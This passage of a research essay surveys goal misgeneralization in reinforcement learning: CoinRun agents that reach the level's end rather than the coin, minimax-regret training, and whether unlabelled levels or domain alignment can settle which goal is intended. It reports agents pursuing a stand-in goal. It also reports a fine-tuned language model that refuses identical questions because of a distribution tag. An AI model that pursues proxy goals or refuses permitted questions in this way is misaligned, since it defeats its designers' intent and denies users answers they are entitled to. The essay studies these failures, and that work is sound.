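Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove conditions under which varied training can fail. If levels that separate the two goals make up 1% of training, an agent within one percentage point of the best possible average reward may still pursue the stand-in in all of those levels. They propose continually training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In their experiments this made agents more robust, though some still pursued the stand-in. The method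 requires a reliable reward in the levels that separate the goals, which an unlabelled target doesn't provide.

Without such levels, the details of training determine which goal the agent adopts. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and these agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

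### What unlabelled levels can and cannot settle

Aligning an agent's representations of training levels with those of unlabelled levels could help it cope with new scenery, as DANN helps a digit classifier cope with coloured backgrounds. But the CoinRun agent had no trouble with the scenery. Its training rewards were consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end", and a designer who wanted either goal would have supplied the same rewards and unlabelled levels.

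Alignment could even favour the wrong goal, because the feature it keeps depends on who collected the frames, not on what the designer wants. Suppose the agent is at the coin, and therefore at the right-hand end, in 10% of training frames. In the new levels, an agent that always runs right might be at the end in 10% of frames and at the coin in 2%. Alignment would then keep the "at the end" feature and discard "at the coin". If the new frames came from a player who hunts for coins, the figures could be reversed, and alignment would keep "at the coin" instead.

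Unlabelled levels can reveal that more than one reward function is possible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no rewards. Their proprietary algorithm compared frames from these levels with the rewarded ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. They then tested four agents on 50,000 levels.

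| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Trained on the candidate that a person chose | 71.7% |

The person's choice provides the one bit of information that the unlabelled levels lack. Averaging the candidates is a reasonable hedge in CoinRun, where going for the coin doesn't always conflict with going right. It would fail on the fruit and vegetable lists, where "not fruit" and "the odd one out" favour opposite options and their average is the same for all five options.

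Aligning representations across domains is more likely to help when the feature that separates the domains is irrelevant to the goal. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions tagged "Distribution: A" and refuses those tagged B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A alone selected Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were identical.

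Barzdukas and colleagues did not try alignment, but it should work here. Features that leave out the tag are perfectly aligned and keep all the information needed to answer. A model with such features couldn't refuse only the questions tagged B. In CoinRun, however, the feature to drop is one of the two candidate goals.
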